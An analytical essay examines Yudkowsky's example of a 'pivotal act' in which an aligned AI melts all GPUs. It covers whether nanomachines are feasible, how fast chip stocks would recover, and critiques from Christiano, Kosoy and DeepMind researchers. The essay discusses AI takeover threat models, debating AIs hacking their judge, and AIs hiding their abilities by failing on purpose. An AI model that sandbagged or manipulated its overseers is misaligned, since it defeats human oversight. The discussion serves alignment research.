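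Some readers think the strawberry task is a bad model because it is too hard to align. One critic argued that even a well-aligned AI might fail it, because about 1.8 people die every second and an AI that cared about them would not want to make two strawberries and then stand idle. The critic also thought it unnatural for training to produce a mind that pursues a single goal with great skill and then stops completely. The "(only)" in the GPU example raises a similar problem, since an AI with humane goals would want to do more with its machines than destroy chips, and its builders would have to prevent that too.

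The task may also be a poor measure of capability. Another commenter guessed that a thousand researchers could do it in about a hundred years by breeding simplified strawberries and controlling their growth cell by cell. Others doubted that this would work, because small differences between growing cells quickly become large ones. But if patient work is enough, the task mostly tests how fast an AI can run many small experiments, and is a weaker test of whether it can have ideas that humans can't.

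### Whether such machines are possible

All of this assumes that somebody could build self-copying nanomachines that work in the open air. The detailed case for powerful nanomachines comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed rigid machinery, often made of diamond-like material, that puts reactive molecules exactly where they need to bond. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could do at least as well as Drexler's designs, and probably better. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and build themselves from elements in the air.

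Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was the idea's most famous critic. He argued that a mechanical arm small enough to handle atoms would itself be made of atoms, so its "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. In a 2003 exchange with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News*, he added that controlling a chemical reaction requires something very much like an enzyme. Enzymes work in water, and living things have never used them to make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and only needed to bring reactive molecules together in the right position. Drexler had the stronger argument on this narrow point, since Smalley was mostly refuting a machine that Drexler had not proposed.

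The physicist Richard Jones made a stronger objection in *Soft Machines* (2004). At the scale of molecules, heat constantly shakes everything and surfaces tend to stick together. The soft, flexible machinery of living cells takes advantage of these conditions, whereas rigid gears would have to work against them. His argument suggests that the most promising nanomachines would be more like biological ones, with many of the same limits, though it does not prove that Drexler's machines are impossible. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the field in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing would eventually be, which undermines treating Drexler's figures as a lower bound.

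Experiments have not settled the matter. Researchers can place single atoms on a surface with the tip of a microscope, and they can design proteins and strands of DNA that fold into precise shapes in water. Both methods build with atomic precision, but the first is very slow and the second works with only a few kinds of material. As of October 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose machine of Drexler's type that can build a copy of itself.

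For the GPU example, time may be a more serious problem than physics. A LessWrong commenter with experience building hardware argued that thinking of a solution was usually less than 1% of the work, and the rest was building it, finding out why it failed and trying again. Even standard electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times and up to a year during the chip shortage. Biology would not necessarily be faster. By the commenter's account, Pfizer was trying to cut the time for one batch of its COVID-19 vaccine from 15 weeks to 8, with the whole production line already in place. A team that needed several rounds of building and testing could easily use up the 3 months to 2 years that Yudkowsky allows.

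Another commenter replied that nanotechnology should be compared with life, which copies itself and builds large structures from common ingredients without factories. The hardware engineer accepted this for everything after the first machine, but pointed out that somebody still has to build that one. Yudkowsky's supporters can also cite AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Some critics had doubted that even a superintelligence could do this. But proteins consist of a few standard parts whose behaviour scientists have studied for decades, so predicting their shapes doesn't show that an AI could design an entirely new kind of machine with hardly any experiments.

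### What remains of the example without them

If no AI could build such machines, the level *G* in the inequality *M* ≤ *G* would not exist, and the example would not set an upper bound on the least demanding act. Yudkowsky would then need a different act to set the bound, such as one that uses robots or cyberattacks, and these have their own problems. For comparison, the hardware engineer cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Its makers knew exactly which equipment they were attacking, but by the best estimate the engineer knew of, it destroyed only about a tenth of the centrifuges.

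If the machines are possible but take ten years to develop, *G* does exist, but the AI would probably finish too late. The engineer also pointed out that the same delay would slow down a hostile AI that needed nanomachines to take over the world. That might give humanity more time than Yudkowsky expects. But a hostile AI might be able to kill most people with an engineered disease, which would take much less new technology. No disease can find and destroy GPUs, so slow nanotechnology could make melting them harder without much reducing the danger from a hostile AI.

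Yudkowsky's hope of restricting a superintelligence to engineering nanosystems also depends on the physics. One reader asked how anyone could know that the technologies needed for a pivotal act can be designed without thinking about minds. If progress takes years of experiments by large human teams, the AI will have to manage, persuade and perhaps deceive people, which is the kind of thinking he most wanted it to avoid.

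The alignment problems in the example do not depend much on nanotechnology. A fleet of ordinary drones sent to destroy every GPU would also need a definition of a GPU, a way to spare the people nearby and a reliable way to stop.

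## Whether destroying the GPUs would stop AGI

Destroying every AI chip on Earth would not be a pivotal act by Yudkowsky's own standard if the machines did it in one night, hurt nobody and then switched themselves off. The chip factories would still be standing, and so would the data centres, with their power lines and cooling, so the owners could order replacements the next day.

Yudkowsky set that standard in the comments under the first published log. A reader thought it was ridiculous that only a dangerous AI could come up with a pivotal act, since anyone of average intelligence could think of firing a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory in the world. Yudkowsky answered that this would be big but not pivotal, because "a generation later they've rebuilt the semiconductor fabs" and everyone is back in the same position. Or algorithms would improve during that generation until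 an AGI could run on the old GPU farms, which the bombs had missed. He thought the world would then be different but not obviously better.

He wrote that the lasting version does count as a pivotal act. In that version, the machines also block any new system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". A single wave of destruction would only cause a short and expensive delay.

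The reader thought a delay was worth more than that. If AI were about to kill everyone within six months to two years, ten more years would give people 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. Another commenter replied that if a workable act needed no superhuman intelligence, somebody would already be doing it. This argument is weak for bombing factories, because the states that own nuclear weapons have never wanted to use them this way, so their inaction isn't evidence about whether it would work. Yudkowsky's objection is better because it concerns what happens after the bombing.

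### How fast the chips would come back

The length of the delay depends mostly on how fast the industry is growing. The calculation that follows is original arithmetic, not a published estimate. Let *S* be the world's stock of AI chips on the day of the melting, and suppose that the stock had been doubling every *d* months. Without the melting, it would be *S* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> after *t* months. The melting removes the *S* chips that existed at the start but none of those made later. If production continues on the same path, the stock after *t* months is therefore

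*S*(2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> − 1)

This equals *S* again when 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> = 2, so *t* = *d*. Melting the GPUs once sets the stock back by one doubling time, whatever its size.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, gives the newest world total. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Perhaps 16 million of those "H100-equivalents" were running, since new chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the unit compares how many 8-bit operations each chip can do per second at its peak, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Most estimates for individual chips are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but this hardly matters here because *S* cancels out of the answer.

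The doubling time matters much more. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. But that average included a surge in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, covering only the period since 2024, is 2.5-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 9 months. Epoch AI also found some signs of a further slowdown, though they were not statistically significant. These figures are for new chips, but when growth is steady the total stock doubles at the same pace.

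With *S* at 20 million and *d* at 9 months, the stock would recover as follows:

| Months after the melting | Stock if it had not happened (millions) | Stock after it (millions) | Share of the expected stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 21% |
| 6 | 32 | 12 | 37% |
| 9 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 18 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| 24 | 127 | 107 | 84% |

After two years, the world would have about five-sixths of the chips it would have had anyway. The delay would also be shorter for anyone who needs more hardware than exists today. A project that needs 80 million H100-equivalents would be delayed by less than three months, because the lost 20 million are a small part of what the factories produce by then.

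Production might not keep growing at the same rate. Owners may hesitate to buy chips that somebody could melt again, or they may pay far more to be first in the queue. But even if monthly output stopped growing at the time of the melting, the factories would replace the whole stock in about 13 months.

A single rival could be re-equipped before the whole stock was replaced. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts all the computing power that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving its customers, at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, the world's factories would make that much in about five weeks, so a government that seized their output could equip one laboratory very quickly. A company that received only its usual share would wait nine months. Installation might add between a few weeks and three months, judging by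 what the cloud company CoreWeave reported in 2025. Supply has grown since then. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which produces chips for Google, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

This is a problem for the one-time version of the plan, because the careless builder Yudkowsky fears needs only enough chips for one lethal system.

### If the factories go too

Destroying the factories as well would make recovery take much longer. Suppose that nobody can make AI chips for *R* months, and that production then resumes at its old level and growth rate. The stock returns to *S* after *R* + *d* months. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. If *R* is 48 months, the stock takes 57 months to recover, compared with 9 months if the factories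 survive.

Production would probably restart at a lower level. If the first new factories made a tenth as much as the old ones and output then grew at the usual rate, the recovery would take about six and a half years. TSMC also built in Arizona while its suppliers were intact and its engineers could rely on working factories in Taiwan. If every factory were destroyed at once, along with the companies that build their machinery, the gap could easily be longer. Yudkowsky's estimate of a "generation" is on the high side, but it isn't absurd for a nuclear attack.

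Bombing the factories alone would leave about 20 million H100-equivalents working, and a lethal AGI may need only a small fraction of that. Melting the chips alone would leave rivals with almost no hardware, but only for a few weeks or months. Doing both would leave everyone else without much AI hardware for several years, much longer than Yudkowsky's window of 3 months to 2 years. That still wouldn't meet his standard, because people would eventually rebuild and the same danger would return.

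### A limit of one networked GPU

The machines therefore have to stay and enforce a rule. Yudkowsky's limit of one networked GPU works because companies train large models by dividing the work among thousands of chips. GPT-4's training took roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations by common estimates. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so it would need around 1,600 years alone. Four chips, Yudkowsky's later limit, would need about 400 years.

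The rule also has an advantage over a ban on GPUs, since people could keep using them for games and medical scans. The machines would not have to destroy a doctor's computer unless somebody connected it to others for a forbidden purpose. However, they would have to watch every network, and a limit on the number of chips would not limit the size of each chip. The American company Cerebras already sells a processor that would count as one chip even though it takes up an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into dozens of chips.

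Some estimates put the human brain's computing speed near that of one H100. If they are right, the rule would also let anyone own enough hardware to run a human-level mind, and it could stop AGI only until someone learned how to write a program that runs such a mind on one chip.

### CPUs and redesigned chips

One commenter on the logs pointed out that ordinary processors (CPUs) can do much of the same work as GPUs. The commenter recalled a paper, written entirely by Intel employees, in which a group of CPUs had been competitive with the GPUs of the time, and noted that Intel had an obvious interest in that result. CPUs have improved since then, and some now have built-in circuits for AI arithmetic. Very roughly, a recent server CPU is between a tenth and a hundredth as fast as an H100. If it is a fiftieth as fast, a million CPUs could in theory repeat GPT-4's training in about a month. In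 practice it would take much longer, because so many slow chips would lose a lot of time exchanging data, but a large cloud company or a state could afford to try.

Some AI chips are neither GPUs nor CPUs. Nvidia's chips made up just over 60% of the computing power in Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate, and Google's and Amazon's own designs made up much of the rest. Destroying only GPUs would leave Google and Amazon with millions of working chips, but Yudkowsky clearly meant his machines to destroy those too.

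The remedy is to destroy more kinds of computer. The commenter imagined a curve that runs from destroying nothing, which doesn't slow AGI, to destroying every computer, which stops it indefinitely. (The commenter called destroying every computer a "Butlerian jihad", after the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.) Destroying more computers slows AI more, but it also does more damage to supply chains and everything else that people run on computers. Melting only the GPUs was attractive partly because society can live without them. If the ban had to include server CPUs, the team would be shutting down banks and hospitals, and the act would no longer meet Yudkowsky's requirement that it spare vital infrastructure.

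The same commenter expected chip designers to try to evade the machines. Designers could study which chips were destroyed and which were left alone, then design an AI chip that passed for a permitted CPU. They could easily test a prototype by leaving it on a shelf to see whether it melted, and they could keep trying until one survived. The machines would therefore have to keep recognizing new disguised chips indefinitely, in addition to identifying today's GPUs.

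Another reader replied that the team might need further moves to "keep the table flipped", but that in such a scenario it could make them. An AI that can design the first machines can probably update them faster than chip companies can design and manufacture disguised chips. But the builders wanted to align the AI for one limited job, after which it would stop. They would now need it to keep outwitting human engineers for as long as the ban lasts, which would give any flaw in its aims years to cause trouble.

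In a different LessWrong thread, a commenter concluded that any truly pivotal act would make the AI team a world government powered by AGI. The commenter dismissed long-lasting nanomachines as "cute", because people would find ways around their definition of a GPU. The other side in that thread had already conceded that melting the GPUs would not be pivotal by itself, and defended the example only as a rough sign of how difficult and powerful a real act must be. Calling the team a world government goes a little too far, since it could enforce a single rule and leave all other laws alone, but it would need to permanently inspect every country and overrule every government on that subject.

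### Better algorithms on old hardware

Better algorithms are a problem for the lasting ban as well as for the bombing of factories. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts that training and inference (running a finished model) are becoming efficient so quickly that smaller, cheaper models will soon match today's best. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of nearly 1.8 came from getting more work out of each unit of computing power. That factor covers only running models, and training may have become more efficient at a different rate.

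Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power needed for a given result halves every year. After a single melting, the world would regain its old AI capability in under seven months instead of nine, because the same result would take fewer operations. Under the one-GPU rule, the time needed to train GPT-4 would fall from 1,600 years to one year after about eleven years of such progress. An AGI might need far more computation than GPT-4, which would add more years. Even so, a fixed limit will eventually fail if algorithms keep improving, and "indefinitely" is true only if the machines can tighten the rule or stop the research.

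The ban would slow that research, though, so algorithms would not keep improving at the 2026 rate. Researchers discover better algorithms largely by running experiments, and according to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A researcher with one GPU could still test small ideas but could not check whether they work at a large scale. How much slower algorithms would improve is unknown, and the outcome depends heavily on it, because at a tenth of the assumed rate the eleven years would become more than a century.

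### The people who remain

Destroying the GPUs would not destroy the researchers, their published papers, the companies that employ them or the trained models, which companies store on ordinary disks. When new GPUs arrived, a laboratory could load its latest model and carry on. It would have lost months of experiments but almost none of what it had learned. It would also have money, since spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

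Whether these people rebuild would depend on how they interpret the event. Governments might agree to keep the clusters closed if they see it as proof that advanced AI can overpower the world, but if they see it as an attack by one company, they would have strong reason to retaliate and to build their own AGI as fast as possible. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky wrote that the difficulty of an act includes whatever the team must do afterwards to keep things from "falling over immediately".

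One commenter thought a movement to destroy anything made "in the image of a mind" at least seemed possible, but training a swarm to destroy only some computers sounded really hard. If the public supported a ban, police and customs officers could enforce it, and much of the machinery would be unnecessary. They would miss some hidden clusters, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning even one missed cluster may be too many. But inspectors who understand chips can adapt to a new design, and nobody has to align them first. If the public opposed the ban, the machines would have to do all the enforcing, and the team could never safely switch them off.

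### Whether a ban would buy time

Even a perfect ban removes only the time pressure from competitors. A LessWrong writer argued that an AI that shut down every rival project might still not buy much time, because the people in charge could face "internal time pressure" to launch a much more powerful AI quickly.

In one version of the scenario, the United Nations Security Council authorises an AI that permanently stops all unauthorised projects and guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal its designers choose. A worldwide electorate must then choose that goal in a hurry. Nearly all the candidate goals are good, but one has an unnoticed flaw in how it adds up everyone's preferences, and would produce a successor AI dedicated to gently reducing both suffering and the number of people. Most people would live very pleasant lives for centuries, and humanity would die out contentedly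 after a few dozen generations. A final safety check fails because the simulated judge is too anxious to object to a world where everybody seems happy. Although the act has saved humanity from almost certain death, humanity may still go extinct because nobody had enough time to find the mistake.

A commenter objected that something that doesn't buy ample time is not a pivotal act. Others pointed to Arbital's example of uploading fifty researchers, which counts as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail. The writer eventually changed the post's title for a different reason: an act that stops all rivals may not be good overall, because it also makes it more likely that somebody will successfully build an AI with a terrible goal.

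The scenario shows that shutting down rivals and gaining time are different things. It assumes that the new AI must be launched soon, so it doesn't show that internal pressure is likely. Some pressure of this kind is easy to imagine under Yudkowsky's GPU ban, which is supposed to last until somebody unlocks it. Companies that lost their chips would want them back, and so would patients waiting for drugs that AI might help to discover. Whoever could lift the ban would have to refuse them until the alignment problem was solved, without knowing how long that would take.

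The ban could also make the alignment problem harder to solve. Some people propose using the extra time to run uploaded researchers for a thousand subjective years, but critics say that anyone able to do this would already have AI beyond the human level. The plan would also need enormous computing power, so the team enforcing the ban would have to exempt its own machines.

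## The example as a test of alignment proposals

In point 6 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that many clever-sounding alignment proposals "fall apart" once somebody asks how they would help align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Some proposals would only produce a system too weak to do that, so a careless rival could still destroy the world. Others could produce a strong enough system, but it would no longer be easy to align, because the reasons for trusting the method applied only to weak systems.

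Yudkowsky has made the same demand of junior researchers in person. According to a listener, whose account he reviewed and considered incomplete, the researchers wanted to start with a human-level "oracle" (an AI that only answers questions) and have it build a human-level agent. Yudkowsky interrupted to ask what they wanted the system to do. They said they wanted it to share human values and not kill anyone. He asked whether that meant doing something about GPUs, or about politics. When they wondered whether the system could work this out for itself, he replied that they would be giving a superintelligence complete freedom and hoping to survive. He compared them to startup founders who talk excitedly about their database but can't say who their customer is.

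### Trying the test on debate

Debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, shows how the test works. Two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The designers hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so honest answers will win even when both AIs are much smarter than the judge.

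Suppose a judge has to decide whether a design for a GPU-melting nanomachine is safe. One AI defends the design, and the other claims that one part would make the machines attack hospital computers too. They argue about smaller and smaller details until they reach a claim the judge can check, such as the result of a short calculation. If the AIs can reduce every dangerous flaw to a claim like that, the judge can safely approve a design that no human could have invented.

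A commenter on Yudkowsky's chat with Shah thought that debate failed the test. The commenter argued that AIs that plan hard enough to win would probably also think of hacking the judge or the opposing AI, and doubted that AIs that don't plan like that could do anything pivotal. Shah replied that he did not see why they couldn't, since humans don't "try" in this strong sense either and are still very capable. He has a point, but nobody has shown that an AI could design working nanomachines without that kind of planning.

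The test at least makes clear that supporters of debate need to describe an AI that can plan well enough to design the machines and still prefers winning the argument honestly to cheating. However, a proposal that fails the test isn't necessarily useless, because melting the GPUs is only an upper bound on the power required.

### The argument that no weak act exists

The test would matter much less if some easy act could save the world. A weak pivotal act is one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out, and Yudkowsky says there are none. His argument is spread over points 6, 7 and 11 of *AGI Ruin*, and it runs roughly as follows:

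1. Somebody must stop everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world, and must do it by a single very large act.
2. People can't do this without an AGI, because the rivals they need to stop are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped.
3. They therefore need an AI that can solve problems they were not close to solving themselves.
4. An AI that can do this is able to do great harm, so its builders can't rely on weakness to keep it safe.
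5. Nobody knows of a sufficient ability that an AI could learn through millions of cheap, safe practice runs, so both its skill and its good behaviour must carry over to a dangerous task that it has never practised.

The builders therefore have to align a system that could kill everyone if they got it wrong. Yudkowsky says there is no reason why a weak pivotal act should exist, and that people have looked for one without success. He does not claim to have found a deep obstacle to one.

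The step from the second premise to the third is the weakest. People often fail at a job because they are too few or too slow, even though they understand every part of it. A million copies of a competent AI engineer could finish in a month what a thousand human engineers would need decades to do, without having any idea a human couldn't have had. Yudkowsky could answer that a million tireless engineers are not passively safe either. That is a good answer, but the danger would then come largely from their number and speed, which are easier to limit than a superintelligence's ideas.

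Another response is to deny that an AI capable of melting all GPUs must be dangerous in general. In one LessWrong discussion, a commenter hoped for an AI that was superhuman at designing nanotechnology but no better than a person at hacking or predicting its operators. The other participant expected any AI that could design working nanotechnology to also be far better than humans at hacking. AlphaFold 2 is some evidence for the commenter's view, since it can't hack, but designing a new kind of machine is harder than predicting protein shapes.

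### What DeepMind's researchers thought

Yudkowsky had imagined DeepMind as the first company to build an AGI, so its safety researchers' opinion of this argument is relevant. Eight members of its alignment team rated the points in *AGI Ruin*, speaking for themselves and not for the company. Vika (2022), in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, dates their answers to 12 August 2022. The table counts the comments members wrote to explain their ratings of the relevant points. Not everyone commented on every point, so the rows don't add up to eight.

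| Point in *AGI Ruin* | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5. Building a very weak system is not enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6. A pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. There are no weak pivotal acts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 9. The builders must run a system able to kill everyone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 11. Cheap, safe training can't produce the ability needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

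According to the team's summary, point 6 was among the four claims, out of more than forty, that members disagreed with most. They thought somebody had to end the period of acute risk, but rejected the assumption that a few actors would do so by a single unilateral act. Their objection was therefore mainly to the first premise.

The three comments that agreed with point 7 are consistent with this because each qualified its agreement. One member agreed that no weak act exists if a "pivotal act" has to be a single powerful action that flips the gameboard. Another agreed if the act has to prevent any other AGI from ever being created. The third added caveats about cooperation. So a member could accept that no weak AI can perform a pivotal act and still deny that the world needs one.

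Yudkowsky pictures a tiny group responsible for saving the world. The member who objected most strongly thought he had this backwards, and expected a tiny group to want an extremely ambitious and dangerous AGI while most of the world would prefer many systems that are each more limited. People representing that majority could then stop the few, and an AGI would be more useful for explaining the risks or designing better regulations. This would also undermine the second premise, since the builders would no longer face opponents of equal strength. The objection depends on the majority noticing the danger and acting in time, which Yudkowsky does not expect.

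### Having AI do the alignment research

Ngo suggested having AI speed up alignment research as a pivotal act, which Yudkowsky considered more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. Yudkowsky said that if people could align an AI well enough to do alignment research, they should first have it carry out a different pivotal act that needed less alignment. Ngo called this a crux.

Ngo mainly questioned the fourth premise. He thought an AI that solved intellectual problems would be safer than one that tried to bring about outcomes in the world. Such an AI might understand the world much better than people do and still be less "agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue goals of its own. He pointed out that GPT-3 could do some reasoning without being very agentic. He also thought that humans want power largely because their ancestors evolved to compete for it, and that nobody would have to train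 an AI scientist to compete for power.

Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever its programmers call the task, and that a mind powerful enough to solve alignment would have to think about subjects in which dangerous strategies are easy to find. He agreed with Ngo that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world, but he thought Ngo was underestimating how much the two abilities have in common.

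He also made two concessions that narrow the disagreement. He thought an AGI about as clever as a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. And if humanity could be saved by proving one theorem slightly beyond human reach, a shallow system with a huge memory and a lot of search might manage it. His example was aliens who promise an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He didn't think alignment research was anything like that. A computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable way to check that a new alignment method will work on a superintelligence.

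AI companies now use AI to write much of their own code, including code for training new models, and this has not destroyed the world. So using AI this way is less dangerous at today's level of capability than a reader of the 2021 chat might have expected. But Yudkowsky was talking about an AI that could solve alignment. A system that speeds up programming may also bring a lethal AGI closer. Ngo's plan works only if AI speeds up alignment research early enough and by more than it speeds up everything else.

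### Speeding up human researchers instead

Arbital gives another example of a way to accelerate alignment research, which is to upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. Human minds would do the thinking, so nobody would have to trust an AI's ideas about alignment. The researchers would be no smarter than before, so the example supports the idea that speed alone can be pivotal.

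The plan still fails as a weak pivotal act because an AI that can invent nanotechnology and a working brain scanner is already dangerous. The plan's only advantage over melting the GPUs is that the scanner can stay in one building, so the builders have fewer details to get right.

The researchers would still depend on the outside world. A 12-week wait for electronic parts would feel to them like 2,300 years. They could do mathematics and run simulations, but they could not quickly test their ideas on new hardware. They would also need 500,000 H100s to run fifty brains at 10,000 times normal speed, if one H100 could run a brain at normal speed. That is somewhat less than a third of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. However, estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands, and splitting one brain across 10,000 chips might not make it run 10,000 times faster.

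Christiano doubts the order of events in Yudkowsky's stories, in which an AI suddenly produces nanotechnology or brain emulations in an otherwise familiar world. He thinks that many kinds of limited AI could greatly speed up research before then. If so, by the time a team could upload fifty people, AI would already be doing most of the research, and the uploads would add much less.

### Christiano's reply

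Christiano (2022) replied to *AGI Ruin* the month it appeared, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts much of its argument, including that AI could disempower humanity in an abrupt coup, that only a few years or even months may separate weak systems from very strong ones, and that persuading the world not to build powerful AI would be hard. But he calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided".

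He rejects the first premise because he thinks many smaller contributions can greatly reduce the risk even if none of them is decisive. Aligned AIs can advance alignment research and show convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. They can also use up "free energy", his term for the opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already fixed most insecure computers, a rogue AI will find it harder to steal computing power.

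Christiano also doubts that people need an AGI to restrict dangerous projects. He admits that a successful policy of this kind would be historically unusual, but he gives it a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving by any route. Someone would have to be very confident about how governments will behave to prefer building an overwhelmingly powerful AI, and Christiano doesn't think Yudkowsky knows enough about government to be that confident.

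In answer to the fifth premise, Christiano expects early AIs to carry out impressive projects by learning small tasks with quick feedback and then combining these skills in large collaborations, at first with many humans involved. Nobody would have to train one AI on safe exercises and then trust it to go straight to inventing nanotechnology. He also thinks Yudkowsky confuses the claim that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepts, with the claim that earlier experiments and failures can't teach them much, which he rejects.

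In this plan, humans would have to check what the AIs produced. Christiano says that in almost every field of research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. A participant in a 2026 LessWrong discussion was more doubtful about the GPU example, arguing that even if humans could eventually understand the machines' design, it might take them months or years to be sure that the machines would attack only GPUs and not people. A team with a deadline of a few months could not wait that long.

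The claim that AI will speed up alignment research in time also has a gap. Christiano expects that once AIs can double the pace of AI research, they will also be able to greatly speed up alignment work. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy answered in a later review that this is far from obvious, because it may be much easier to specify a goal for capabilities research than for alignment research. An AI can practise making another model score higher on a test, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a future superintelligence will be safe.

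Kosoy also questions Christiano's reason for expecting plenty of warning. Christiano argues that training rewards AIs for impressive work, so it should weed out those that hide their abilities, and people should see many slightly less impressive systems before any system can build nanotechnology. Kosoy replies that an AI trained in a field with lots of data could move to a field with little data and fail there on purpose, and that the few results available would not be enough to train this habit out of it.

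### Whether an AI needs a named task

Christiano objects more broadly to the question "what do you want the system to do?" He wants aligned AIs to do nearly everything, including running factories, writing software, enforcing laws and helping with alignment. His goal is "competitive" alignment, meaning aligned AIs that perform about as well as unaligned ones, so that people who use them can defend themselves against a smaller group that uses unaligned AI. He sees no reason to choose one great task in advance. He compares asking for a simple story about a world full of AI to asking somebody in 1800 with a crystal ball to explain the year 2000.

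Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that competitive alignment would not be enough. If attack is easier than defence, he argued, one misaligned AI may find a way to kill everybody even when the aligned AIs are just as powerful, so a pivotal act would still be necessary. Christiano answered that people could say the same about terrorists, and that societies respond to new weapons with better defences, laws and treaties, and perhaps eventually a strong world government. He added that AIs might do thousands of years' worth of thought and work in five calendar years, and he did not see why people now should plan a decisive act for such a distant situation.

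Another commenter defended research without a named task by comparing it to cryptography. A mathematician who invents a safer way to store passwords does not need to know what people will do after they log in. Someone objected that doing good is outside the scope of a password system but is more or less the point of alignment. Both are right, because a researcher studying how AIs form goals may not need a final use for the results, but a team that claims to have a plan for survival does.

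### One act or a defence system

Kosoy is more pessimistic about current alignment methods than Christiano is, but she shares some of his dislike of the term "pivotal act". She says the term brings in too many assumptions and tends to start political arguments. She prefers to talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, which could be a single powerful AI or many systems that different people operate over a long period. She thinks nobody yet knows which form is realistic.

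Of the five premises, Kosoy therefore rejects only the part of the first that calls for a single act. She keeps Yudkowsky's test but drops the GPU example, asking whether an alignment method can produce an AI capable enough to defend the world. She applies this test to factored cognition, an approach in which humans check an AI's work in many small pieces. She doubts that anyone could divide the work of creating a defence system this way, because a reader may have to learn a new way of thinking to follow a complicated argument, and nobody can learn that from one small piece.

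The LessWrong commenter who compared AI safety to a nuclear power plant's layers of defence also argues that the concept of a pivotal act creates a false discontinuity. Once people divide actions into pivotal and non-pivotal, they divide AIs into strong ones that can carry out a pivotal act and weak ones that can't. Then they divide safety tools into those that work on strong AIs and those that help only with weak ones. People end up treating differences of degree as yes-or-no questions. A tool that lets researchers understand 60% of what a model is doing instead of 40% may then appear worthless, because it does not make a "strong" system safe.

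He also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. He suggested looking instead for forces that gradually push AI in a safer direction. For instance, companies may find that better-aligned products sell better or that alignment research helps them design more competitive systems. He did not claim these forces would be sufficient.

His opponent in the thread answered that vague plans seem easier only because nobody has spelled out their difficulties. Another participant was unsure about the idea of pivotal acts but thought it captured something important, which is that the period of acute risk has to end at some point and many plans that would help a little would not end it. The complaint about yes-or-no thinking is fair against people who dismiss useful but partial safety tools. It is less convincing as an objection to Yudkowsky's test, because a continuous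 process also has to reach the point where a reckless project can no longer kill everyone.

### How long a lead lasts in 2026

These disagreements partly depend on whether one team will be far enough ahead to act alone. The AI industry in 2026 is an imperfect guide to Yudkowsky's period of 3 months to 2 years, but it shows how long technical leads last now. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then, the leading model has changed repeatedly, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have recently announced new flagship models within weeks of one another.

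In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models anyone can download trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. It had also found that a single high-end gaming GPU could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Yudkowsky's proposed limit of one networked GPU would not stop anyone from running such a model. The true lags may be longer than estimated, because developers can tune models to do well on tests and the leading companies may have better unreleased systems.

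If AGI spreads at the same rate, the deadline will be at or below the short end of Yudkowsky's range. This doesn't refute his claim that somebody must stop careless actors, and it makes the problem more urgent, but it also makes his solution less plausible. A team with a three-month lead would have to design, build and release its machines in about the time it takes to receive an order of electronic parts. Its rivals would also have AIs nearly as good as its own, which they could use to detect and resist the plan.

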